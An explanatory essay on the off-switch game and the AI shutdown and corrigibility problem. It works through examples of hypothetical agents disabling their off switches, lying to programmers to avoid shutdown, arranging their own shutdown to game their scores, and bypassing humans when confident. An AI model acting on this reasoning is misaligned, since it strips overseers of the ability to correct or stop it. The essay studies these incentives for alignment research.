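# The off-switch game: what it shows about AI shutdown and how it is misreported

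## The shutdown problem before the game

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that a person can turn off. A human and a robot play one round, in which the robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the model to ask when a rational robot has a reason to leave its switch working. In short, they found that it does when it is working for the human, is unsure what she wants, and expects her to choose well. All four researchers were at the University of California, Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

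The shutdown problem goes back at least to Alan Turing. In a 1951 radio lecture, quoted on the first page of the 2016 paper, he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but still found the prospect humbling. The remark leaves open whether a machine that thinks better than its owners would let them turn it off. Many people assume it would. In *The Off Switch*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Hadfield-Menell attributes this assumption to Sarah, a fictional researcher who sees no danger in advanced AI because "we can just turn off systems" that become a problem. He replies that stopping a system may be expensive, that it may be hard to tell when to stop it, and that a capable system may act to prevent the stop.

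### Why a machine might resist

The worry that an AI might resist shutdown relies on a model of choice from economics. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds the results to get the action's expected utility. A rational agent, in this technical sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

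A hypothetical robot has one task, to fetch a cup of coffee, and gets a utility of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and it otherwise always succeeds, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the robot can disable the switch before setting out, with a one in a hundred chance of failing as a result, that plan has an expected utility of 0.99, so the robot disables the switch. It does this even though its utility function gives no value to survival, because a robot that is switched off can't deliver coffee.

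The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this argument its general form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is turned off, so any action that allows this has very low utility for the robot, and it will try to prevent it. The same holds for almost any other goal. Later writers call self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning a subgoal that serves whatever the final goal is. Omohundro called it a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems, he argued that the robot may kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because a utility function that counts only chess attaches no penalty to murder.

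In a talk whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that a machine should maximise expected utility because any other way of choosing wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using time and energy without ending up better off. He thought a system that could inspect and rewrite itself would remove flaws of this kind. That is a prediction about very capable systems, and one can doubt it and still accept the arithmetic in the coffee example.

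The 2016 paper contrasts Omohundro's view with the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. It cites a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, available as Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. LeCun says there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." But he was listing common misconceptions about AI and emotions, and he never mentions an off switch, so the paper's version is much more specific than his. He returned to the theme in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), which argues that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct.

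This barely affects Omohundro's argument, which does not involve an instinct. Russell shares Omohundro's worry but agrees with LeCun about instinct. In "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" (*Scientific American*, June 2016), he wrote that a machine's wish to go on existing is neither innate nor put in by humans. It arises because a machine cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, so a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch. The 2016 paper shortens this to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." That line has become the usual shorthand for the argument, and Russell uses a version of it in his lecture slides.

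A better objection is that the machine may not represent its own switch at all. An ordinary chess program searches through board positions, and "unplugged" is not a board position. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, uses this point to argue against Omohundro that the program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. That seems right for existing chess programs, but the objection does not apply to a system that plans in the wider world and knows it has a switch, which is the kind of system Omohundro had in mind.

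### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned the worry into a design problem in *Corrigibility*. They wrote it for a workshop at the January 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and keeps these properties when it modifies itself or builds new systems. The researchers used shutdown as a test case because it is the crudest kind of correction, and did not plan to attach literal buttons to real agents.

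Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a first attempt at their goals, the utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single utility function that meets five criteria:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
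2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In every other respect it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing how much utility U_S should give for shutdown. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10, that there is an even chance of a press, and that the agent can tell a lie that guarantees nobody presses but reduces its score by 1. If shutdown is worth 2, honesty is worth 6 and lying is worth 9, so the agent lies. If shutdown is worth 20, honesty is worth 15, while frightening the programmers into certainly pressing the button is worth 20. Soares and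 colleagues warn that this second case could be dangerous, because the agent might deliberately cause harm to get itself shut down. (*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), a later defence of agents that aim at their own shutdown, includes a reply to this worry.) With these numbers, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press if shutdown is worth between 8 and 10. That range narrows as the penalty for lying shrinks, and if there is no penalty, shutdown must be worth exactly 10, the same as ordinary work.

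A fixed payoff cannot hold that balance for long. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. The authors therefore examined a technique, due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, that keeps the two sides equal as circumstances change. When the programmers press the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

Here E is the expected value, which the designers compute separately for each first action the agent might take. The correction adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the value it expected from shutting down. Each first action then has the same expected value whether or not a press follows. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it will not give up any value, however small, to change the odds of a press.

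The same indifference makes the design fail the second, third and fourth criteria. An agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed has no reason to care whether the button works. Suppose it is writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on a shutdown command, so it fails the fourth criterion. It fails the second and third for a different reason. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It values each action as though no press will happen, and with the arm in place "no press" implies heads, so it values building the arm at 10 and builds it. "Corrigibility" calls this managing the news, because the agent arranges its own shutdown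 in every disappointing case and then scores its plan as if those cases could not happen. The paper adds that Armstrong's own version avoids the heavy-machinery failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sum up the 2015 work by saying that designers can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. That is stronger than what Soares and colleagues prove. They show that one construction produces indifference but then fails, and say only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the two functions will work. The 2016 paper does, however, give its own short argument that indifference is the best designers can achieve. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth U_a, shutdown is worth 0, and the human is treated as a chance event that lets the action through with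 probability p. Deferring to her is then worth p × U_a, which lies between U_a, the value of acting at once, and 0, the value of switching itself off. Deferring therefore never beats the better of those two options. It can tie when p is 0 or 1 or when U_a is 0, and a tie leaves the robot indifferent.

### The assistance game and the 2016 paper

Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected the idea that an agent uncertain about its own utility function would accept correction. Their counterexample is an agent whose task is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It is uncertain what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty covers the details of the goal, not the possibility that the programmers stated it wrongly.

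The Berkeley group nevertheless built on uncertainty, using a model in which the machine is uncertain about what a particular person wants. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formalised this in June 2016 in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, usually shortened to CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's goals from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell explained the difference on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk. A robot that watches a person's morning routine and naively adopts the goals it infers will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In the cooperative version, it makes her coffee while she washes. The person cooperates too. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that she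 has an incentive to act informatively, because the robot then becomes more useful to her. Hadfield-Menell describes CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game and the off-switch game as one example of the family. He also told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building today's systems as solutions to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

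Starting from this model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed two things in the shutdown problem. Their robot works for the human, so her pressing the switch is different from a lightning strike cutting the power. The robot also does not assume that it can measure what is good for her, so her decision whether to press the switch is evidence about the value of its action. Uncertainty alone would have made no difference, because an agent that can learn nothing more about its goal behaves as if it were certain of the average of the possibilities. This robot has a reason to wait for the human because it can learn from her choice.

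Russell had already described the idea informally in his *Scientific American* essay, where the robot benefits from being switched off because it understands that the human will press the switch only to prevent something against her values. The formal paper, *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, appeared on arXiv in November 2016 and was presented in the main track of the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (proceedings, pages 220 to 227).

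Some people invert the paper's result and say the game shows that AI will resist shutdown. They leave out the condition that the robot treats its objective as certain. Others overstate the result and say the game shows that an AI uncertain about its objective will accept shutdown. They leave out the conditions on how well the human chooses and what the robot believes.

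## How the game works and why an uncertain robot waits

### The rules and the payoffs

Russell explains the game with a hotel booking in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, retells the example with a traveller, Alice, and her robot assistant, Rob. Rob can book Alice into an expensive hotel but doesn't know whether she would be glad of it. It has three options:

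1. Book the hotel at once, without giving Alice a chance to stop it.
2. Switch itself off, so that nobody books anything.
3. Defer, which means telling Alice that it would like to book the hotel and waiting for her answer.

In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Rob the robot can act (a), switch itself off (s), or propose the action and wait (w(a)). Acting stands for every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. If Rob waits, Alice either lets it go ahead or presses its off switch, and the game ends. If Rob acts or switches itself off, nothing Alice does makes a difference.

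The payoffs depend on one unknown number, U_a, which is how good the booking would be for Alice.

| Rob's choice | If Alice would press the switch | If Alice would allow the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U_a |

Each cell shows one payoff for both players because Rob's goal is to maximize Alice's utility. Only the bottom row has different entries in its two columns, so deferring is the only choice that lets Alice affect the outcome.

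Setting the utility of shutdown to zero is a convention. Only differences between utilities affect a choice, so subtracting the value of shutdown from every outcome changes nobody's decision. A negative U_a therefore means that the action is worse for Alice than having Rob off, though the action may still be good in itself. U_a can also be positive for an action that is bad for her. If switching Rob off halfway through a job has a utility of −5 for Alice and letting it finish has a utility of −3, then U_a is 2, and she should let it finish.

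In the model, Alice can't write down her utility function correctly, which is usual for people who give objectives to complex systems, but she can judge a particular proposal when she sees it. This is plausible for a hotel, since most travellers couldn't list everything they care about in a room but can say yes or no to a specific one.

The rules also require that, if Alice allows the booking, Rob makes exactly the one it described. Nalisnick's University of Amsterdam lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, list this requirement among the model's limitations because designers may find it hard to enforce.

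Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the game simple on purpose. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person model of the temptation to betray a partner, which researchers use to think about much more complicated situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, the human could stand for the human race and the robot for all AI systems. They leave several complications to future work, including a penalty for disabling the switch and a second human.

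### The incentive to defer

Rob's belief about U_a assigns probabilities to its possible values. In Russell's example, every value between −40 and 60 is equally likely. Booking at once is then worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range, and switching off is worth 0. If those were the only options, Rob would book.

To work out what deferring is worth, Rob needs to predict how Alice will respond. Suppose she is rational in the game's sense, so she allows the booking exactly when U_a is zero or more. U_a is above zero in six tenths of its range, where it averages 30. In the other four tenths it averages −20, but Alice presses the switch in all of those cases and gets 0 instead. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

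Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this margin Δ (delta), the incentive to defer, and define it for any belief and any human:

Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

The robot calculates the expected value E using its own beliefs. π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows the action when its utility to her is U_a. For a rational human, this probability is 1 when U_a is zero or more and 0 when U_a is negative, but the formula also covers humans who sometimes choose badly or at random. The first term is the value of deferring, because the robot gets U_a if she allows the action and nothing if she presses the off switch. The second term is the value of the robot's better alternative, either acting at once (worth E[U_a]) or switching itself off (worth 0).

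If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If Δ is negative, it does better by acting at once or by switching itself off, depending on which is worth more. If Δ is zero, deferring ties with the best alternative. For the hotel, Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. (Anyone who checks the original should know that its text introduces Δ as the difference between a and the next best option. The formula compares w(a) with the best of the rest, and all the results follow the formula.)

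Δ depends only on what Rob believes about U_a and how he expects Alice to behave, so it predicts what Rob will do even if both beliefs are wrong.

### Why a rational human makes waiting worthwhile

By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative when the human is rational. If the robot also gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad, Δ is positive, so deferring is the single best choice. The proof compares deferring with each of the other options.

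Deferring is never worse for the robot than acting at once. If the action is good for the human, she allows it, so both choices yield U_a. If the action is bad for her, she presses the switch, so deferring yields 0 while acting yields a loss. Averaged over the robot's belief, the advantage of deferring equals the probability that the action is bad multiplied by the average loss when it is bad. In the hotel example, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

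Deferring also has an advantage over switching off. Both yield 0 if the action is bad, but if it is good, deferring yields U_a and switching off still yields 0. The advantage is the probability that the action is good times the average gain when it is good, which for the hotel is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Because Δ measures deferring against the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of these two advantages:

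Δ = the smaller of Pr(bad) × average loss and Pr(good) × average gain

Probabilities and the average sizes of losses and gains can't be negative, so Δ can't be negative, which is the first part of the theorem. The second part is that Δ is greater than zero if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, because both products are then greater than zero and Δ is the smaller of them.

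The paper's proof of the second part also gives a lower bound for Δ. If Rob thinks there is at least a 5% chance that the booking is worse than −10 for Alice, the expected loss that deferring avoids is at least 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A similar bound applies to the gain, and Δ is at least the smaller of the two bounds.

Rob gains by asking only if Rob is unsure whether U_a is above or below zero. If Rob's belief is uniform between 10 and 90, Rob is very unsure how much Alice will like the hotel but sure that she will like it, so Δ is 0. If the belief is uniform between −5 and 5, the range is eight times narrower, but the chance of a loss is one half and the average loss is 2.5, so Δ is 1.25. "An uncertain robot will defer" is therefore too loose a summary of the theorem, even when the human is rational.

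The theorem also covers a pessimistic robot. Suppose Rob's belief runs from −60 to 40, so booking is worth −10 on average and Rob would do better to switch itself off than to book without asking Alice. Deferring to her is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Rob proposes the hotel anyway, in case she wants it. Soares and colleagues had asked for an agent with no incentive to press its own shutdown button, and Rob has no such incentive within this one round.

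### A press that carries no information

Rob's reason to wait depends on the link between Alice's choice and the value of the booking. Suppose Rob again believes U_a is uniform between −40 and 60, but Alice now ignores the proposal and uses a random device that allows 60% of bookings, whatever they are worth to her. A rational Alice would also allow 60%, so from Rob's point of view he is as likely to be switched off as before, but he no longer has a reason to wait.

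The random device allows good and bad bookings at the same rate, so deferring to it is worth 60% of the average, or 0.6 × 10 = 6. Booking at once is still worth 10, so Δ is now −4 and Rob bypasses Alice. If Rob instead has the pessimistic belief from −60 to 40 and the device allows 40% of bookings, deferring is worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4, so Rob switches itself off.

If the human presses the switch at random, deferring can never beat the better of the two solo options, regardless of the robot's belief or the rate of presses. When the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, deferring is worth p × E[U_a], so the earlier argument about a robot that is certain of U_a applies with the average in place of the known value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues as essentially this version of the game, with the human as a chance event.

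Deferring to the rational Alice is worth 18 and deferring to the random device is worth 6. The difference of 12 is the covariance between her choice and U_a, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For the random device, this covariance is zero. A human who is usually right but sometimes wrong falls between the two cases, and for her the sign of Δ depends on how often she errs and how confident the robot is.

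### Waiting as a way to learn

The paper describes the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to a standard result in decision theory, which Neth presents in the form the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that chooses now takes the action with the highest expected utility given its present beliefs. An agent that first learns something, without losing any utility in the process, updates its beliefs and then takes the action with the highest expected utility given the new ones. Good showed that the second agent can never expect to do worse, because it can always ignore what it has learned and take the action it would have taken anyway. It expects to do better whenever some possible finding would change its choice, and the amount by which it expects to do better is the value of the information.

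If Rob chooses now, it books, and the expected utility is 10. Suppose Rob could first find out, without losing any utility, whether Alice would like the hotel. With probability 0.6 she would, and Rob books, for an average utility of 30. Otherwise Rob does nothing, because booking would give an average utility of −20. The expected utility is then 18, so finding out first raises it by 8, which equals Δ.

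The two figures agree because a rational Alice makes the same choice Rob would make if it knew her preferences. Rob learns only whether she likes the hotel, not how much, but that is enough to choose between two outcomes. Even if Rob could read the exact value of U_a, it would still expect 18.

The analogy has limits. Good's proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing to learn and will update its beliefs correctly. By deferring, Rob commits to obeying Alice's answer as well as hearing it, which matters once Rob has reason to doubt what the answer means.

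### How small the incentive can become

Theorem 1 applies even when the robot is highly confident its action is good. Neth illustrates this with a second hotel. Rob's belief about it is uniform between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure Alice would want it. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5. Rob still defers, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Information is worth little when it is unlikely to change a decision, and here Alice's answer changes Rob's decision only one time in ten, in cases where the average loss is 5. For uniform beliefs over a range from −L to G with a positive average, the incentive is Δ = L² ÷ (2 × (L + G)). L is squared because shrinking it makes a loss both less likely and smaller. Both of Neth's ranges are 100 wide, so cutting L from 40 to 10 divides the incentive by 16. If the range ran from −1 to 99, booking would be worth 49 on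 average and Δ would be 0.005.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for normal beliefs, which follow the familiar bell curve. The mean is the robot's best guess at U_a and the standard deviation measures how unsure it is. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. When the robot's best guess is that the action is worth 1, the formula gives these values:

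| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

When the robot's best guess (the mean) is 1, halving the standard deviation from 2 to 1 cuts the incentive to wait, Δ, to about a fifth, while halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts Δ by a factor of more than 2,000. The incentive also shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. With a standard deviation of 1, Δ is about 0.4 when the mean is 0 and about 0.0085 when the mean is 2 or −2.

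A robot that perfectly maximises expected utility defers for any positive Δ, whether it is 8 or two millionths. But the game leaves out any drawbacks of waiting, and when Δ is small, even a slight drawback can outweigh it. Suppose that the delay while Alice reads Rob's message reduces her utility by 1 unit. Rob still asks about the first hotel, where asking adds 8 units, but it books the second without asking, because asking there adds only 0.5. In the last row of the table, a delay that lowers utility by two millionths of the action's expected value is enough to make the robot act alone. A chance that the human presses the switch by mistake can have the same effect.

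People most need an off switch when a robot is confident and wrong, and a confident robot has the weakest incentive to leave the switch working. The theorem still applies if the robot gives some probability to being wrong, but the incentive may be so small that almost any practical consideration outweighs it.

The same numbers can be read more favourably. A useful assistant should not ask about everything, and if asking has a downside, it is sensible to ask only when Δ outweighs it. Under this rule, Rob checks with the user about the doubtful hotel and books the obvious one without asking. How well the rule works depends on how accurate Rob's confidence is, and the designers have to get that right.

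### The designer's trade-off

If confidence weakens a robot's incentive to defer, a designer could strengthen that incentive by making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this approach has a drawback.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows roughly how customers vary, perhaps from market research, and she expects the robot to receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. In the hotel example, the signal might be a record of Alice's past bookings. Under probability theory, how far the robot should shift its belief depends on how noisy the signal is. The designer can keep the robot unsure by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is, so that it learns less from the signal and has a stronger incentive to defer.

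In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", customers' utilities and the noise in the signal both followed normal distributions. Raising the robot's standard deviation, which made it less certain, increased Δ, its incentive to let itself be switched off. But customers' average utility was highest when the robot had the correct amount of uncertainty, and it fell when the robot was less certain than that. When the robot had more actions to choose from, a given increase in Δ reduced utility more.

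Theorem 1 rules out such a loss when there is only one possible action and waiting has no downside. A rational human catches every bad action, so deferring to her always gives her the best available result. The paper explains that the loss can occur with more possible actions because a completely uncertain robot can't pick the right one to propose. Alice can veto a bad hotel, but her veto doesn't tell Rob which hotel would have been better.

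A simplified example with two extreme versions of the robot shows the effect. Suppose Rob can propose one hotel from a list, and each hotel's value to Alice is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. An informed Rob can work out every hotel's value from her past bookings, so it proposes the best one, or does nothing if they are all bad. An uninformed Rob ignores the bookings, proposes a hotel at random and relies on Alice to reject it if it is bad.

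| Hotels on the list | Average utility with the informed Rob | Average utility with the uninformed Rob | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 11.4 |

The uninformed Rob's incentive to defer is 4.0 however long the list is, while the informed Rob's is 0, because Alice can't tell it anything it doesn't already know. Keeping Rob uninformed therefore preserves the strong incentive, but the utility lost rises from nothing with one hotel to about three quarters of the attainable utility with ten. If Alice sometimes made mistakes, the uninformed Rob would lose utility even with one hotel, because it would leave decisions to her that it could have made more reliably from the evidence.

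Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. An overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Nalisnick adds that an agent that always stops to ask doesn't automate anything, and he warns that this would happen if its prior were so broad that every action had some chance of being bad. In the basic game, when asking is free and the human is rational, a one in a million chance that an action is bad is enough to make the robot ask about it.

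The paper also infers from a small model that designers will find it harder to create incentives for oversight as an AI's decisions become more complex. In that model, the robot may propose only one action, and the human may only accept or reject it. If the uninformed Rob could show Alice all ten hotels and let her pick, she would recover the whole loss of 11.4, but she would be doing the work she wanted an assistant for.

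## How certainty and human mistakes remove the reason to wait

Rob waits for Alice because it doesn't know whether she would like the hotel, and because it expects her answer to be right. A designer can't count on either condition, because AI researchers often give the machine an objective and no reason to doubt it, and people sometimes press the wrong button.

### A robot that is sure of its action

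Suppose Rob is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10 to Alice. There is nothing left to average over, so Δ depends only on that number and on π, the probability that she allows this particular booking:

Δ = π × U_a − max(U_a, 0)

If U_a is positive, Rob's best alternative to deferring is to book at once, so Δ = −U_a × (1 − π). For a hotel worth 10 that Alice would wrongly reject one time in twenty, Δ is −10 × 0.05 = −0.5, and Rob books without asking. If U_a is negative, its best alternative is to switch itself off, so Δ = U_a × π. For a hotel worth −10 that Alice would wrongly allow one time in twenty, Δ is again −0.5, and Rob switches itself off because asking her could only lead to a bad booking.

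Δ can't rise above zero in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that if the robot is certain of U_a, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. "Optimal" includes ties here. A rational Alice always allows the good hotel, so deferring gives Rob exactly what booking at once would, and Rob has no positive reason to leave the switch working. Only Alice's answer to this one proposal matters. If she said yes to every hotel, she wouldn't be rational in the game's sense, but a Rob that is sure the hotel is good would still lose nothing by asking her.

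(Readers who check the proof will find its two cases the wrong way round. The paper prints −U_a × (1 − π) for bad actions and U_a × π for good ones. Both expressions would then be zero or more for every possible human, which contradicts the corollary. The corollary itself is right, apart from the trivial case where U_a is exactly 0 and all three options tie.)

The paper's abstract claims that agents which take their reward function for granted, treating their objective as known and certain, "have an incentive to disable the off switch" unless the human is perfectly rational. The derivation supports this only for an agent that is sure its action is good and thinks the human might stop it anyway. An agent that is sure its action is bad turns itself off.

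The coffee robot from Omohundro's argument fits the narrower description. It has a one in ten chance of being switched off, so Δ = −1 × 0.1 = −0.1. Disabling the switch carries a small risk, which cuts the advantage of doing so to 0.09. If that risk had reduced the robot's expected utility by more than 0.1, the robot would have left the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the corollary unsurprising because a robot that knows U_a precisely knows what it is supposed to do. If it thinks the human might choose badly, it should take steps to prevent that. This is sensible when the robot's certainty is justified, but a robot that is certain and wrong bypasses the human just as readily.

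Rob can lose his reason to wait without knowing the exact value of U_a, as long as he is sure of its sign. Suppose he believes it is between 10 and 90, with an average of 50. Any rejection by Alice would then be a mistake. Δ is 0 if she is rational, but falls to −0.02 × 50 = −1 if she mistakenly rejects 2% of hotels, regardless of what they are worth to her.

### A human who errs when little is at stake

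As an example of a person the robot should not obey, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school. Something could be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond to it. The example is about limited reasoning, and they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

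Most people fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfectly rational Alice. To model them, the paper uses a "noisily rational" human, who sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when the choice hardly matters. The probability that she allows the action is

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U_a/β))

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how error-prone she is, in the same units as utility. At U_a = 0 the probability is one half. It climbs towards 1 as the action gets better for her and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. When β is close to zero, the climb is so steep that she is practically rational. When β is very large, the curve is nearly flat and she might as well toss a coin.

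The two earlier hotels, with beliefs from −40 to 60 and from −10 to 90, show what this does to Rob.

| β | Chance that Alice allows a hotel worth 20 to her | Δ for the first hotel | Δ for the second hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 98% | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 88% | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 73% | 3.7 | −2.8 |
| 50 | 60% | −0.6 | −9.4 |

With β at 10, Rob asks Alice about the first hotel but books the second without asking. She is equally careful in both cases, but Rob is more confident about the second hotel, so her answer is less useful and her mistakes do more damage. He stops asking about the second hotel once β passes about 6.6, and about the first once it passes about 43.

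With β at 10, the formula has Alice allow a hotel worth −100 to her less than once in 20,000 times, and real people make serious mistakes more often than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a very simple kind of suboptimality and say that real human decision-making is complex and hard to model. They chose a curve with one adjustable number because it lets them plot the boundary between asking and not asking. In their plots, the toddler example falls in the corner where the robot is nearly certain that its action is good and the human's choices are very noisy.

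### What the incentive is made of

Theorem 2 in the same paper splits Δ into a part that favours waiting and a part that counts against it. It assumes that the robot's belief about U_a is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it allows any smooth pattern of human behaviour:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is a correction, where the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, and she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, its best guess is to do nothing, and she corrects it by letting the action go ahead. The product |μ| × Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

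The symbol π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly Alice's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better for her. E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a loose measure of her rationality. Multiplying E[π′] by σ² gives the covariance between her decision and U_a. This covariance separated a rational Alice from the random device.

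The first hotel splits the same way, even though Rob's belief there is uniform. The covariance was 12. Rob's best guess was a utility of 10, and a rational Alice overrules him 40% of the time, so overruling him at random that often would lose 4 on average. Subtracting 4 from 12 gives Δ = 8. The split holds for any belief because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The theorem needs the normal distribution only to rewrite the covariance as σ² × E[π′].

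The proof uses the fact that, for a normally distributed X and a smooth function f, the average of X × f(X) equals μ × E[f(X)] + σ² × E[f′(X)]. Substituting U_a for X and π for f gives the value of deferring, μ × E[π] + σ² × E[π′], where the second term is the covariance. The robot then subtracts the value of its best alternative. If μ is positive, that alternative is worth μ, so the result is the covariance minus μ × (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a press. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the result is the covariance plus μ × E[π], where E[π] is the probability that she allows the action. Both cases match the theorem. The paper's own proof again attaches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but its definition of Pr(C) and its final formula are correct.

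A rational human is the extreme case, since her π jumps from 0 to 1 where U_a is zero. All of the slope is concentrated there, so the theorem reduces to the earlier formula for normal beliefs. As σ shrinks towards zero, the covariance disappears and only −|μ| × Pr(C) remains. This is Corollary 1 again, in which the robot can only lose by letting someone overrule it.

If E[π′] is negative, meaning the human tends to approve worse actions more readily than better ones, the robot never defers to her. If μ is exactly 0, meaning the robot has no idea whether acting beats doing nothing, the loss from random overruling disappears, and the robot defers to any human whose approval rises with U_a, however noisy she is.

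For the noisily rational human, the slope is π × (1 − π) / β. The product π × (1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to say yes or no and close to zero when the robot can predict her answer, so predictable answers weaken the incentive to wait. A large β also weakens it. If β is much larger than both |μ| and σ, the slope is about 1/(4β) and she overrules the robot about half the time. The robot then defers roughly when σ² is greater than 2 × β × |μ|. For example, if its best guess μ is 1 and β is 50, it defers only when its standard deviation σ exceeds about 10. If β is 100, σ must exceed about 14.

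### Other beliefs and other mistakes

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that bell-shaped beliefs and a logistic model of human error are not usually natural assumptions. They set out to find the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In their account, the choice depends on how confident the robot is that it would decide correctly, and how confident it is that the human would if asked. She might decide wrongly because her preferences are inconsistent, or because she can't process the information in time, as in stock trades that take milliseconds.

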